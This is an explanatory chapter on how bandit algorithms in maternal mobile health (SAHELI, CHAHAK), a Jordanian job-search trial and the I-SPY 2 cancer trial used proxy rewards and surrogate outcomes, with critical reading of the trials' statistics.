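Eva's reward, a laboratory result, was one step away from the outbreaks that Greece wanted to prevent, but the reward in India was several steps away from the health of mothers and babies. ARMMAN, a Mumbai charity, runs mMitra, a free service that phones pregnant women and new mothers every week with a recorded health message lasting a minute or two. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line. Around 22% drop out within three months, and many others stay enrolled but stop listening.

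Health workers can phone these women to explain what the messages are for and to fix practical problems, such as a call that always comes at a bad time. They can make about 1,000 of these calls a week, but about 20,000 women join each month. ARMMAN and researchers at Google therefore built SAHELI to choose whom to call. *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the first restless bandit deployed in public health.

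### One point for thirty seconds

In SAHELI's two-state model, a woman is "engaging" (state 1) if she listened to at least one message that week for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" (state 0) if she didn't. The reward for her is simply the state she moves to next, 1 or 0. The program chooses its calls to maximise

E [ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ sᵢ,ₜ₊₁ ], with no more than k calls a week,

where sᵢ,ₜ₊₁ is the state of woman i in the following week and γ is the discount factor.

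ARMMAN's experts helped to set the 30-second threshold. The phone company's logs supply the measure automatically for every woman, every week, and no measure of health could be collected that way. But listening to a second message in the same week, or to more than 30 seconds of a long one, adds nothing to the reward.

The logs also don't record who is holding the phone. When the researchers later asked 134 people who remembered a health worker's call from a year earlier whether it had helped them listen more regularly, four replied that they had not asked their wives. Half said it had helped, because they now knew more about the service, and 22% said "not really". Another thirteen said the call had corrected their delivery date, so they now got the right information. That correction could matter more than extra listening for a woman who had been hearing advice for the wrong month, but the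 reward counts it only if she then listens in more weeks.

### How SAHELI ranks the women

The Whittle index takes a simple form here. For a woman who isn't listening, let p₀ be her chance of listening next week without a call and q₀ her chance with one. Let p₁ be the chance that a woman who is listening carries on without a call. As long as a call does less for women who already listen, the index of the woman who doesn't is

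W = (q₀ − p₀) / (1 − γ(p₁ − p₀)).

The top line is the gain next week. The bottom line extends that gain into later weeks, because a woman who starts listening may continue to listen.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and neither Rekha nor Sunita is listening. Without a call, each has a 10% chance of listening next week. A call would raise this to 30% for Rekha and 40% for Sunita. Once she is listening, Rekha has a 90% chance of listening again the week after, and Sunita has a 30% chance. Their scores are

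Rekha: 0.20 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.80) = 0.20 / 0.28 = 0.71

Sunita: 0.30 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.20) = 0.30 / 0.82 = 0.37

Rekha gets the call, although a call would help Sunita more next week. Not calling Rekha would be justified only if it earned a bonus worth 0.71 of a week of listening.

A woman who has just enrolled has no record to estimate these chances from. The team therefore sorted past participants into 20 groups by how they moved between the two states without calls, and trained a model to assign each newcomer to a group from registration details such as age, income and language. Each group had one index value per state, so 40 values covered everybody. The assignments gave only rough predictions, which differed from the observed chances by 0.40 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that gap is probably noise, because each woman's record is short.

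SAHELI learned the probabilities from past records before deployment and, unlike Eva, did not explore. Verma and colleagues report that the model had needed no updates since then.

### The trial of 2021

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) tested an early version of SAHELI on 23,003 women before the system went into service. The researchers randomly divided the women into three groups of almost equal size. In the first group, health workers called the women whom the bandit ranked highest, an average of 225 a week. In the second, they called the same number in order of enrolment. In the third, they initiated no calls, although women in every group could request one. The health workers didn't know which group a woman belonged to.

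The outcome was the number of engagement drops. Each week, the researchers subtracted the number of women in a group who were listening that week from the number who had been listening at the start. They added up these drops over seven weeks.

| Comparison | Reduction in engagement drops | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit against no calls | 32.0% | 0.044 |
| Calls in rotation against no calls | 5.2% | 0.740 |
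| Bandit against calls in rotation | 28.3% | 0.098 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The comparison with no calls meets that standard, but the comparison with rotation doesn't. The rotation comparison is the one that tests the algorithm, because both groups got the same number of calls from the same health workers.

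Even so, the estimated difference between the two ways of choosing whom to call is large. Over the seven weeks, about 1,575 calls to each group prevented an estimated 622 drops in the bandit group and 101 in the rotation group, or 0.4 and 0.06 extra weeks of listening per call. But the 32% reduction in drops changed overall listening much less. Across all 7,668 women in the bandit group, it added about one listener per hundred women in an average week.

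Mate and colleagues also found that, among women who weren't listening when they got a call in the first week, 31.2% in the bandit group and 13.7% in the rotation group were listening by the seventh week. These figures overstate the bandit's benefit if it picked women who would have started listening again anyway. Comparing the whole groups avoids this problem.

### A rule against calling too soon

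SAHELI could at first call the same woman again after three weeks. About 30% of women who weren't listening started to listen after a first call, but only 20% did after a repeat call. The two-state model couldn't represent this drop, because in it a call's effect depends only on whether the woman is currently listening. The team and ARMMAN's experts raised the minimum gap between calls to the same woman from three weeks to twelve.

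Women who need a second call are often those for whom the first one failed, so comparing first and second calls partly means comparing easier cases with harder ones. The fall from 30% to 20% therefore doesn't prove that second calls are less effective. Either way, the health worker's time was probably better spent on someone new.

To enforce the gap, a woman in the model passes through dummy "sleeping" states after each call. A gap of η weeks needs 2η + 2 states, so the change increased the number of states from 8 to 26 and made the index slow to compute. The team then calculated the index as if the gap were permanent, which needs only four states and runs 25 times faster. They reasoned that discounting shrinks rewards more than 12 weeks away to almost nothing, but that depends on the discount factor γ. At 0.9, a reward 12 weeks away keeps 28% of its value. One call per woman later became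 the actual rule, because ARMMAN discouraged further calls to women whose listening hadn't changed.

The reward stayed the same throughout. What the health workers and their managers knew about repeat calls entered the system as a constraint.

To check the deployed version, the team followed 5,000 women who registered between February and April 2022 and an equal number of similar women who got no calls from health workers. Over 12 weeks, SAHELI prevented 30.5% of the engagement drops, close to the trial's result. Women in the SAHELI group listened to about 60,000 more seconds of messages in total, an average of 12 seconds per woman, including those who weren't called. Verma and colleagues give no p-value for this comparison. It also had no group called in rotation, so it can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the calls.

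### Training the predictions on the decisions

SAHELI originally worked in two stages. It first predicted each woman's chances of listening as accurately as possible and then used the predictions to plan the calls. Accuracy can be the wrong objective, because more accurate predictions can lead to worse choices about whom to call. Suppose one call is left, and it would raise one woman's chance of listening by 20 percentage points and another's by 15. If SAHELI predicted gains of 17 and 18 points, it would call the second woman, even though each prediction is off by only three points. If it predicted 40 and 5, it would be much less accurate but would correctly call the first woman.

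Decision-focused learning trains the prediction model on the quality of the decisions its predictions lead to, so errors that don't change who gets a call are penalised little. On its list of research studies, ARMMAN describes a field study with 9,000 women in which this method reduced engagement drops more than the two-stage method did, and ARMMAN then deployed it. The measure of a good decision is still how much the women listen, so the method helps the system maximise that reward but doesn't make it a better measure of health.

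### From messages to health

For SAHELI to improve health, a call must get a woman to listen more, she must learn something from the extra listening and act on it, and the action must benefit her or her baby. Earlier trials of the messages gave ARMMAN reason to believe in the later steps. Murthy, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of an mHealth voice message service (mMitra) on maternal health knowledge*, followed 2,016 low-income women from 2015 to 2017, of whom 1,516 got the messages and 500 didn't. The trial was "pseudo-randomised", meaning that chance alone did not decide who got them. A companion paper, *The Impact of an mHealth Voice Message Service (mMitra) on Infant Care*, covers the babies. ARMMAN summarises its findings as better infant care, better maternal knowledge and "a positive trend in birth weight". ARMMAN also lists *The Elusive Path Toward Measuring Health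 Outcomes*, a paper on the lessons of evaluating mMitra.

Those trials compared women who got the messages with women who didn't. SAHELI makes a smaller change, because every woman it considers for a call already gets the messages, and the call affects only how much of them she hears.

*Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) measured how much longer women listened to mMitra's messages after health workers called them. The researchers split 60,464 women who had joined mMitra in late 2022 into two similar halves. In one half, health workers made about 12,000 calls to women chosen by decision-focused learning. In the other, the researchers recorded whom the same algorithm would have picked, but nobody called those women. Comparing the two sets of picks is fairer than comparing called women with everyone else, because the algorithm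 selects women who are unusual in some way. Among the picks who later answered a survey, women who were called heard an average of 7.43 seconds more of each of the next 12 messages than women who were not. The total was 89 seconds (95% confidence interval 46 to 133), or roughly one extra message in three months.

Health workers asked women 20 questions about health knowledge, health practices and the service itself. The women had given birth since the calls and had little schooling, a low income or no phone of their own. The health workers tried 6,448 women, and 3,376 answered. The main analysis included only called women whose listening had risen relative to other women's, and paired each with a similar woman from the other half, which left 218 pairs. The called women scored higher on all but one question, but the difference in total score was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Choosing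 women whose listening rose also tends to select motivated women, who might have scored well without a call. When the researchers included all the pairs, the differences were much smaller. The most striking result for a single question was that called women did better on how a baby responds when someone talks to it (p ≈ 0.002).

### The trial of 34,453 women

A second trial had clearer questions and a better method of comparison. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 34,453 women who had registered between October and December 2023 into halves balanced by stage of pregnancy and past listening. Every woman continued to get the weekly messages. Between February and April 2024 the algorithm picked 4,495 women in each half, but health workers called only those in one half, of whom 3,469 answered.

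The researchers then removed women who had given birth before the calls. Between June and October 2024, interviewers who didn't know which group a woman was in reached 701 of the called women and 850 of the others. The researchers matched women across the two groups who had almost the same Whittle index.

The calls clearly affected listening. From the eight weeks before the calls to the eight weeks after, it rose by 3.6% in the called group and fell by 8.5% in the comparison group. The next table gives the survey results for women who registered in October and November. Scores run from 0 to 100. For most questions, the score is the percentage of women who gave the expected answer, but a few allow partial credit.

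| Question | Not called | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron after delivery | 23.4 | 28.3 | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4 | 30.6 | 0.041 |
| Took the recommended iron in pregnancy | 83.6 | 82.7 | 0.78 |
| Took the recommended calcium in pregnancy | 83.6 | 83.4 | 0.99 |
| Named the pill that prevents anaemia | 45.7 | 43.1 | 0.47 |
| Named the pill that strengthens bones | 49.4 | 49.7 | 0.98 |
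| Knew the baby's birth weight | 99.1 | 99.3 | 1.00 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more | 76.6 | 83.6 | 0.008 |
| Baby should have the first yellow milk | 88.1 | 87.0 | 0.67 |
| First milk should come within an hour | 63.3 | 64.5 | 0.71 |
| Baby should be fed at night | 98.2 | 96.2 | 0.103 |
| Keep the umbilical cord clean and dry | 54.5 | 57.5 | 0.35 |
| Baby smiles back at three months | 69.7 | 72.4 | 0.41 |
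| Told her husband about anxiety | 10.0 | 10.6 | 0.88 |
| Husband then took her to a doctor | 5.9 | 7.4 | 0.37 |
| Heard the mMitra calls regularly | 71.3 | 72.8 | 0.66 |
| Discussed the messages with family | 25.8 | 27.4 | 0.63 |
| Reasons for wanting to listen | 32.0 | 33.1 | 0.60 |
| Family knows about the calls | 84.4 | 85.6 | 0.61 |
| Family listens too | 30.2 | 29.3 | 0.66 |
| Picks up when others are around | 53.8 | 52.4 | 0.63 |
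| Picks up when busy at work | 46.0 | 46.7 | 0.80 |

All of these outcomes are self-reported. Phone logs recorded listening, but the data on pills and birth weights came only from interviews with the mothers.

*Beyond Listenership* presents three results as statistically significant: iron after delivery, calcium after delivery, and birth weight. The iron result misses the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and is about as strong as the result on night feeding, where the called women did worse. That leaves two significant results out of 22, when chance alone would be expected to produce about one. The most striking result of the 2024 study, on the question of how a baby reacts to being talked to, did not recur (p = 0.41).

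The increase in supplement use after delivery is the most believable of the gains. According to the paper, health workers give mothers little advice about supplements at that stage, so a recorded message has more to add. Iron and calcium use also both rose. Even if the increase was real, it was modest, since seven in ten of the women who were called were not taking calcium.

On the birth-weight question, nearly every mother in both groups knew her baby's weight, and an answer scored a point if it was 2.5 kg or more, the usual cutoff for low birth weight. Taken literally, the result means that called women had fewer small babies, although the paper treats it as a sign that they were better at recalling and monitoring their babies' weight. Fewer small babies would be a direct health benefit, far more important than the pills. It would also be a remarkable effect for one phone call, especially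 when the two groups took iron and calcium in pregnancy at almost the same rates. Until someone checks the result against clinic records, chance or a difference in who answered the survey seems a more likely explanation.

The table omits the 12,582 women who registered in December because the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in that cohort. They explain that these women were already listening more, even without calls, and that the messages repeat the important advice, so a little more listening taught them nothing new. This is reasonable, but they came up with it after seeing the result. If it's correct, it also shows a weakness in the reward, which gives the same point for a week of listening whether or not the mother learns anything new.

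Two features of the design weaken the evidence from even the good results. The study counted women in the called group only if they answered the health worker's call but applied no such test to the comparison women, and women who answer the phone may differ in other ways from those who don't. The comparison group also got no calls, so any benefit could come from talking to a health worker rather than from the algorithm's choice of whom to call.

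Google's public account leaves out most of this. In *Making every call count*, Tambe and Taneja, who led the work at Google, write that the women prioritised by the model were about 22% more likely to take iron and 28% more likely to take calcium. They give no p-values and don't mention the December cohort. The percentages are relative, so 22% more likely means about five more women in every hundred. (The published scores for calcium imply a rise of about 25%, not 28%.)

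SAHELI got more women to listen and may have led some of them to take supplements for longer, but nobody has shown that it improved their health. Neither trial measured anaemia, illness or deaths, and the only result that bears directly on a baby's health most needs checking.

### Kilkari and the reward for answering

ARMMAN also runs a much larger service, Kilkari, for India's health ministry. Kilkari sends 72 weekly messages, from the second trimester of pregnancy until the child's first birthday, calling up to nine times a week to deliver each one until somebody answers. To save capacity, it automatically removes any woman who hears less than a quarter of the message for six weeks in a row. More than half the women who enrolled in the state of Odisha in January 2022 were no longer enrolled within six months.

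*Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (Lalan, Verma and colleagues) describes CHAHAK, a system designed to keep more women listening to Kilkari. Its reward is the time a woman spends listening each week, which avoids SAHELI's all-or-nothing threshold. Kilkari doesn't collect the personal details that SAHELI used, so CHAHAK predicts listening from past listening alone. It can offer a home visit from a community health worker or an automated reminder call. When ARMMAN tried both in Odisha in 2023, listening rose by 16% after visits and 5% after reminders.

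CHAHAK ranks women by u/v, where v is the number of weeks before a woman's listening is expected to fall below a set level without help, and u is the number with help. This ratio doesn't quite match the reward. If a visit would keep one woman listening for three weeks instead of one, her score is 3. If it would keep another listening for 20 weeks instead of ten, her score is 2, although she gains ten weeks of listening and the first woman gains two. The ratio favours women who are about to drop out, which may be sensible but isn't the same as maximising listening time.

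The researchers tested CHAHAK only in simulation. With 4,000 simulated women over eight weeks, it added about 50 hours of listening compared with helping no one, while choosing women at random added 31.5. The planner and the simulated women came from models of the same type, trained on overlapping data, so real women would probably be harder to predict.

Another part of the work, choosing when to phone, was tested with real people. Kilkari normally calls at random times of day. In *Learning to Call*, Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues (2025) ran a field trial in two districts of Odisha, using a bandit that chose among seven two-hour slots and received a reward when somebody answered. Each woman's record is too short to show her best slot, so the algorithm assumes that a few underlying patterns explain most women's preferences and finds those patterns by pooling their data.

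For three weeks, all the women got calls at random times. The bandit then scheduled calls to 6,490 of them for two weeks, while the other 6,416 continued to get calls at random times. The bandit's calls got through 46.3% of the time and the random ones 44.8% (p = 0.0006). The bandit's group had already been half a percentage point ahead in the first three weeks, so the gain was closer to one percentage point than to 1.5. Tambe and Taneja mention improvements of up to 12% in certain time slots. The 12% was the relative gain in late afternoon, the best of the seven slots, when 36.0% of the bandit's calls got through, compared with 32.2% of the random ones.

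Pooling the data seems to have been necessary. The researchers estimated that a simpler rule, calling each woman in the time slot that had worked best for her so far, would have got through only 43.6% of the time, less often than choosing slots at random. Better timing may also do little for the women hardest to reach. *Analyzing and Predicting Low-Listenership Trends in a Large-Scale Mobile Health Program* (2023) found that women who rarely answered were about equally unlikely to answer in every slot except the first and last of the day, possibly because someone else had the phone in between.

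An answered call is an even weaker proxy for health than 30 seconds of listening, because the system earns the full reward when a woman hangs up at once. This may not matter much in practice, since people who answer tend to listen, according to an evaluation of Kilkari reported by The Communication Initiative, a website that summarises research on health communication. However, the evaluation found no significant differences in most of the maternal, newborn and child health outcomes it assessed, and no significant improvement in exclusive breastfeeding. On its own page about Kilkari, ARMMAN highlights higher use of modern contraceptives among people exposed to the messages.

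### What is running in 2026

By July 2026 Kilkari was operating in 26 of India's states and union territories. Women still get voice calls by default, but ARMMAN's *Quarterly Impact Report* (2026) for October to December 2025 describes a WhatsApp version with more than 330,000 subscribers in four states. Neither bandit seems to have become part of the national service. CHAHAK's designers planned a trial in one state next, and Tambe and Taneja describe ARMMAN as still exploring nationwide use of AI in Kilkari.

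*Beyond Listenership* reports that SAHELI had served 350,000 mothers by 2024. ARMMAN now uses mMitra as an "urban sandbox" for testing ideas that it might later bring to Kilkari. mMitra works through public hospitals in Mumbai and Pune and concentrates on high-risk pregnancies. ARMMAN's *Quarterly Impact Report* (2026) for January to March doesn't mention SAHELI. It presents two chatbots as the charity's main AI tools, one for mothers and one for the nurse-midwives who look after them. By then the mothers' chatbot had more than 6,500 users. ARMMAN reports that 59% of their queries were repeat queries and cites this as evidence of strong engagement. A study of the hospital programme's impact in Mumbai was under way at the end of 2025.

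## What happens when the outcome that matters arrives too late to learn from?

SAHELI got a new reward for every woman every week because it used listening as a proxy for health. An employment programme can measure its outcome more directly, by phoning people to ask whether they have a job. But the agency usually cares about work that lasts, so it is hard to decide when to call.

Caria and colleagues' trial in Jordan enrolled jobseekers for about 42 weeks in 2019. If its algorithm had waited a year for each result, it would have assigned everyone before any results arrived. With steady enrolment, it would have assigned about 40% of people before the first results if the wait were four months, and about 14% with the six-week wait the researchers chose.

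### Cash, information or a nudge

About 660,000 Syrian refugees had registered with the United Nations in Jordan. In 2016 the government agreed to provide up to 200,000 work permits for refugees in exchange for aid and better access to European markets. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a humanitarian charity, then ran a programme for people aged 18 to 45 who said they would take a low-skilled formal job at about the minimum wage. The trial of this programme included 1,663 Syrians and 2,107 Jordanians. Three-fifths of the participants were women, and only 2% had wage work at the start.

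The algorithm could assign each person one of three kinds of help. The first was a single payment of 65 Jordanian dinars (about $92), enough to cover about ten weeks of average job-search costs, though people could spend it as they liked. The second was information about job interviews and workers' rights, which corrected common myths, such as that refugees with a work permit lose their UN cash aid. The third was a "nudge", consisting of a four-week planning calendar, a video and text message reminders. A fourth group got only the 4 dinars and the leaflet that everyone received.

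Ordinary Thompson sampling can almost stop using an option that looks poor, which would have left little data for the trial's second aim of learning which help works. Caria and colleagues therefore used a modified version, the Tempered Thompson Algorithm, which assigns option d to a person in group x with probability

(1 − γ)·p + γ/k

Here k is the number of options, and p is the probability, given the results so far, that option d is the best one for group x. γ, the discount factor in earlier formulas, is here the share of people whom the algorithm assigns by an equal lottery. The trial set γ at 0.2 and had four options, one of which was no extra help. If an option was judged 70% likely to be the best, the probability of assigning someone to it was therefore 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2/4, or 0.61. If the other three were each 10% likely to be the best, the probability for each was 0.13. The probability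 for any option could not fall below 0.05 or rise above 0.85.

The floor guarantees some data on every option, but a lopsided split still makes the estimates less precise. Caria and colleagues calculated that if nearly everyone were assigned the favoured option, the margin of error for the others would be about twice that of a trial with equal groups. How much precision to give up depends on how the designer weighs the benefit to participants against the benefit to people a later programme would help.

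The algorithm had to estimate 64 employment rates, one for each combination of sixteen groups and four options, from fewer than 4,000 people. That is about 59 people per rate, of whom about three would be in work at an employment rate of 5%. As Eva did with countries, the algorithm pulled each group's estimate towards the average for the same option in the other groups.

### A reward that hardly varied

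Interviewers phoned each person six weeks after enrollment to ask whether they had wage work. Of those who had received no extra help, 4.9% did. The rate was 0.6 percentage points higher with cash, 0.3 higher with the nudge and 0.5 lower with information, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The algorithm therefore had almost nothing to learn from. According to the researchers' summary on VoxDev, a development economics website, it started adjusting the odds in week nine, but overall the odds of each of the four options stayed close to 25%. The main exception was a group of less educated women who had never worked, almost 60% of whom were getting cash by the end. Caria and colleagues identify these women as Syrian in one passage and Jordanian in another, but their estimates for the two groups fit the Syrian women better. Compared with an equal lottery, the algorithm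 raised participants' employment at six weeks by an estimated 0.2 percentage points, or seven or eight people in the whole trial.

The researchers also estimated what an agency could gain by using the results afterwards. Giving each of the sixteen groups the option that seemed best for it would raise six-week employment by 1.7 percentage points compared with no extra help (95% credible interval 0.1 to 3.4). Giving everybody the single best option would raise it by 0.6 points (−1.5 to 2.7). Targeting would therefore add about one percentage point, or about a fifth of the 4.9% employment rate without extra help.

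That is weak evidence, because the two intervals mostly overlap. The method also can't produce a negative gain. A targeted policy can give every group the same option, so the best targeted policy always looks at least as good as the best uniform one, even if the groups don't differ. Caria and colleagues respond that Bayesian estimates need no separate correction for choosing the option with the highest estimate. This is true if their model describes the groups well, but that is hard to check when each estimate is based on only about three people in work.

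### The same people, asked again

Further surveys followed at two and four months. By then, the results for Syrians looked quite different:

| Syrians' employment | Six weeks | Two months | Four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate with no extra help | 2.7% | 9.1% | 5.2% |
| Added by cash | 1.3 points | 5.2 points | 3.8 points |
| Added by information | −0.4 points | 4.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Added by the nudge | 0.5 points | 3.5 points | 0.3 points |

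At four months, cash had raised Syrians' employment by about 70% and their earnings by 65%. The statistical evidence is good but not overwhelming: the p-value for employment is 0.027, and the equivalent figure after correcting for testing three kinds of help is 0.081. None of the three kinds of help detectably raised Jordanians' employment in any of the surveys.

Cash may have worked by removing obstacles that kept refugees from looking for a job. One Syrian woman told the researchers that she spent the money on medical care, which let her start looking for work, and that she eventually found a factory job. The gains were concentrated among refugees whose households had spent the least at the start.

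But real changes in the job market can't easily explain why employment among Syrians with no extra help rose from 2.7% to 9.1% in less than three weeks. Caria and colleagues suggest that a change of interviewer explains the rise, though they say in VoxDev that they "speculate" about this. A stranger interviewed the refugees at six weeks, while the IRC officer who had enrolled them did so at two months, and they may have been more willing to tell someone they knew about informal work. Many of the additional jobs paid just under the monthly minimum wage, which suggests that they were informal.

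This is probably only part of the explanation. Reported employment also rose among Jordanians who received no extra help, from 6.8% to 12.8%, although they had less to fear from admitting to informal work. People can also overstate their employment to a familiar interviewer, since someone who has accepted money from the IRC may want to give its officer good news.

If the explanation is right, the six-week reward failed mainly because of how the researchers measured it, and less because they measured it too early. A trusted interviewer asking the same question at six weeks might have found the effect of cash.

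Whether that would have been a better reward depends on the programme's purpose. Caria and colleagues write that they chose formal employment at six weeks mainly because of the objectives of the IRC and its donors. For ethical reasons and to protect confidentiality, they didn't ask in their surveys whether a job was formal. If refugees hid informal jobs from the stranger, the six-week survey came closer to counting formal jobs, and the algorithm's result that none of the help produced many formal jobs was correct. The two-month survey counted work that the donors hadn't set out to promote.

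Many participants preferred informal work. In focus groups, men said that factory wages couldn't support a family and that informal work with daily pay was more profitable. Many women wanted to run a business from home. A reward based on what participants wanted would have counted these jobs.

Caria and colleagues simulated the trial with employment at two months as the reward. With no help, 11.2% of people would have found work, compared with 12.4% under an equal lottery and 13.4% under the algorithm. Among 3,770 people, about 45 more would have been in work with the lottery than with no help, and about 83 more with the algorithm. They treated the estimated effect in each group as the true one, but some of the differences between groups are surely noise, so a real algorithm would probably have gained less.

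The IRC's staff guessed at the start of the trial which help would work best. The researchers asked 16 staff in Amman and four senior staff in New York to forecast employment at six weeks, and both groups ranked cash first. Their median forecasts for people who got cash, 20% in Amman and 7% in New York, were too high. The algorithm started with all the options ranked equally, and its six-week data never strongly favored any of them.

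### When an early result can stand for a late one

The usual condition for a valid surrogate, which the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, is

L ⊥ D | S, X

where L is the late outcome, S the surrogate, D the treatment and X the person's characteristics. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Among similar people with the same early result, knowing who got which treatment must not help to predict the late outcome. In other words, the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the surrogate. For an algorithm that maximises S to maximise L as well, a better early result must also go with a better late one in every group.

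Suppose that, in past records, 60% of people with a job at six weeks have one a year later, compared with 20% of people without one. A new programme raises employment at six weeks from 10% to 20%. Based on those records, we would expect employment a year later to rise from 24% to 28%. But the programme achieved its increase by pushing people into the first job available, and only 30% of those with a job at six weeks have one a year later. The true figure is then 22%, which is lower than without the programme. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. An algorithm rewarded for employment at six weeks would assign more and more people to this programme.

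Caria and colleagues used their own data to test whether employment at six weeks was a valid surrogate for employment at four months. They predicted employment at four months from both the treatment and employment at six weeks. If the surrogate were valid, the treatment should have added nothing to the prediction. They could not reject that hypothesis for the three treatments taken together (p = 0.081 for Syrians), and concluded that short-term employment was "not systematically misleading", though not very informative.

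Their figures for cash support a harsher conclusion, that employment at six weeks captured almost none of the effect on Syrians' employment at four months. Cash raised Syrians' employment at four months by 3.8 percentage points. When Syrians with the same employment status at six weeks are compared, the effect is still 3.7 points, more than twice the standard error. Employment at two months captured about a third of the effect. The joint test makes this harder to see because it combines cash with two treatments that had weaker effects at four months.

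### Combining several early measures

One early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. In 2019 the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining many of them into a surrogate index. An analyst first finds older records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome, and uses them to estimate

μ(s, x) = E[L | S = s, X = x],

the average late outcome for people with early results s and characteristics x. S is now a list, which for jobseekers might include employment, pay, applications and savings. The analyst then calculates μ for each person in the new trial and compares the averages between treatments. A bandit could use μ as its reward.

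The older records determine how much each measure counts, and these weights can affect which treatment an algorithm favours. At two months, the nudge had increased Syrians' job applications by 0.65 per person, and cash had increased them by 0.52. An algorithm rewarded for applications would have leaned towards the nudge, which had almost no effect on employment at four months.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. No unobserved factor may influence both the treatment a person gets and the results, a requirement that random assignment meets. The early measures must together satisfy Prentice's condition. And the link between early and late results must be the same in the old records as in the new trial. Predictions of how long a new job will last could be badly wrong, for example, if they are based on records from before a recession.

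Adding measures makes the second assumption more plausible because it leaves fewer unmeasured ways for a treatment to affect the late outcome. It doesn't deal with hidden causes that the early and late outcomes share, a problem that *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) addresses. Good health, for instance, makes people more likely to be working both at six weeks and after a year. If the records don't include health, the index attributes some of its effect to the early job. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such an index will overestimate long-term effects.

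Companies have tested these indices more thoroughly than public agencies, because companies run many experiments and can wait for the results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of targeting customers to raise revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the true 18-month effect. A policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform what the company was already doing.

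In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used a surrogate index based on 14 days of data from Netflix experiments to predict effects at 63 days. About 95% of their conclusions matched those from the full period, but the index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that had a clearly positive effect at 63 days. Agreement could be high despite these misses if most of the changes had no clear effect on either measure.

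Netflix's index used earlier readings of the same outcome. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls this kind of measure an "autosurrogate". The reward in Jordan was also an autosurrogate, because it used employment at six weeks to stand in for later employment. An autosurrogate can seem to need no checking because the early and later measures share a name.

### Tumours that disappear before surgery

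In I-SPY 2, the best-known medical trial of this kind, the outcome that mattered took even longer to arrive. From 2010 to 2022, the trial tested new drugs on women with breast cancer at high risk of returning. The women had chemotherapy, with or without an experimental treatment, before surgery. The goal was to keep them alive and free of cancer, which takes years to observe. The trial instead used pathologic complete response, which means that pathologists find no cancer in the breast or lymph nodes at surgery.

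The trial described in *Adaptive Randomization of Veliparib–Carboplatin Treatment in Breast Cancer* (Rugo, Olopade and colleagues, 2016) sorted patients into eight subtypes using three tumour markers. Within each subtype, a patient's chance of getting a treatment was proportional to the probability that the treatment produced more complete responses than standard chemotherapy. About 20% of patients got standard chemotherapy alone.

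Even this surrogate took about six months to observe, so the trial used a second, earlier one until then. MRI scans at three and twelve weeks showed how much each tumour had shrunk, and a statistical model used the scans to estimate the chance that the tumour would be gone by surgery. Once a patient had surgery, the actual result replaced the estimate and helped correct the model. The Jordan trial could have done something similar, since its two-month surveys began while it was still enrolling people, but its algorithm used only the six-week answers.

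A treatment "graduated" from I-SPY 2 if it had at least an 85% predicted chance of success in a later trial with 300 patients. Rugo and colleagues define success in that later trial as a higher rate of complete response, not longer survival, so the prediction doesn't test whether complete response is a good surrogate for survival.

### What became of the graduates

The first treatment to graduate combined veliparib and carboplatin. In triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs target, the estimated complete response rate was 51% with the combination and 26% without it. The predicted chance of later success was 88%. Side effects didn't count against a treatment unless they led a patient to leave the trial or miss surgery. During this part of the treatment, 71% of women on the combination had severely low white blood cell counts, compared with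 2% of the others.

A larger trial, BrighTNess, then randomly assigned 634 women with triple-negative cancer to chemotherapy alone, chemotherapy with carboplatin, or chemotherapy with carboplatin and veliparib. *Long-term efficacy and safety of addition of carboplatin with or without veliparib* (Geyer, Sikov and colleagues, 2022) reports results after a median follow-up of four and a half years. An "event" means that the cancer progressed or came back, or that the woman developed another cancer or died.

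| Treatment | Complete response | No event after four years | Died during follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy alone | 31% | 69% | 14% |
| With carboplatin | 58% | 79% | 10% |
| With carboplatin and veliparib | 53% | 78% | 12% |

The combination of veliparib and carboplatin did as well as predicted from I-SPY 2, but veliparib contributed nothing. I-SPY 2 had offered the two drugs only as a pair, so no choice of reward could have separated their effects. The surrogate was not at fault, since in BrighTNess it correctly showed that carboplatin did just as well without veliparib. The improvement from carboplatin lasted, although the comparison with chemotherapy alone was not part of the original plan and the differences in deaths were not statistically significant.

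Other trials of carboplatin gave mixed results. In GeparSixto, it raised the rate of complete responses and increased the share of women free of disease after three years from 76% to 86%. In CALGB 40603, it raised the rate of complete responses from 41% to 54% but had no effect on how long women remained free of events (hazard ratio 0.99, where 1 means no difference). Yet women in that trial whose tumours disappeared did far better than those whose tumours didn't. A surrogate can predict very well which patients will recover without showing whether a treatment helps them.

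On a rough calculation, the CALGB result is weaker evidence against complete response as a surrogate than it looks. In BrighTNess, 11% of women with a complete response later had an event, compared with 33% of the others. If each additional complete response lowered a woman's risk by those 22 points, CALGB's 13-point increase in complete responses would have prevented about three events per hundred women, which a trial of 443 patients could easily miss. The same calculation predicts six fewer events per hundred women from carboplatin in BrighTNess, where the actual difference was eleven. Geyer and colleagues also note that more women on carboplatin in CALGB missed several doses of their main chemotherapy drug, which may have offset some of the benefit. Complete response is assessed at surgery, so it would not have reflected that harm if the harm appeared only later.

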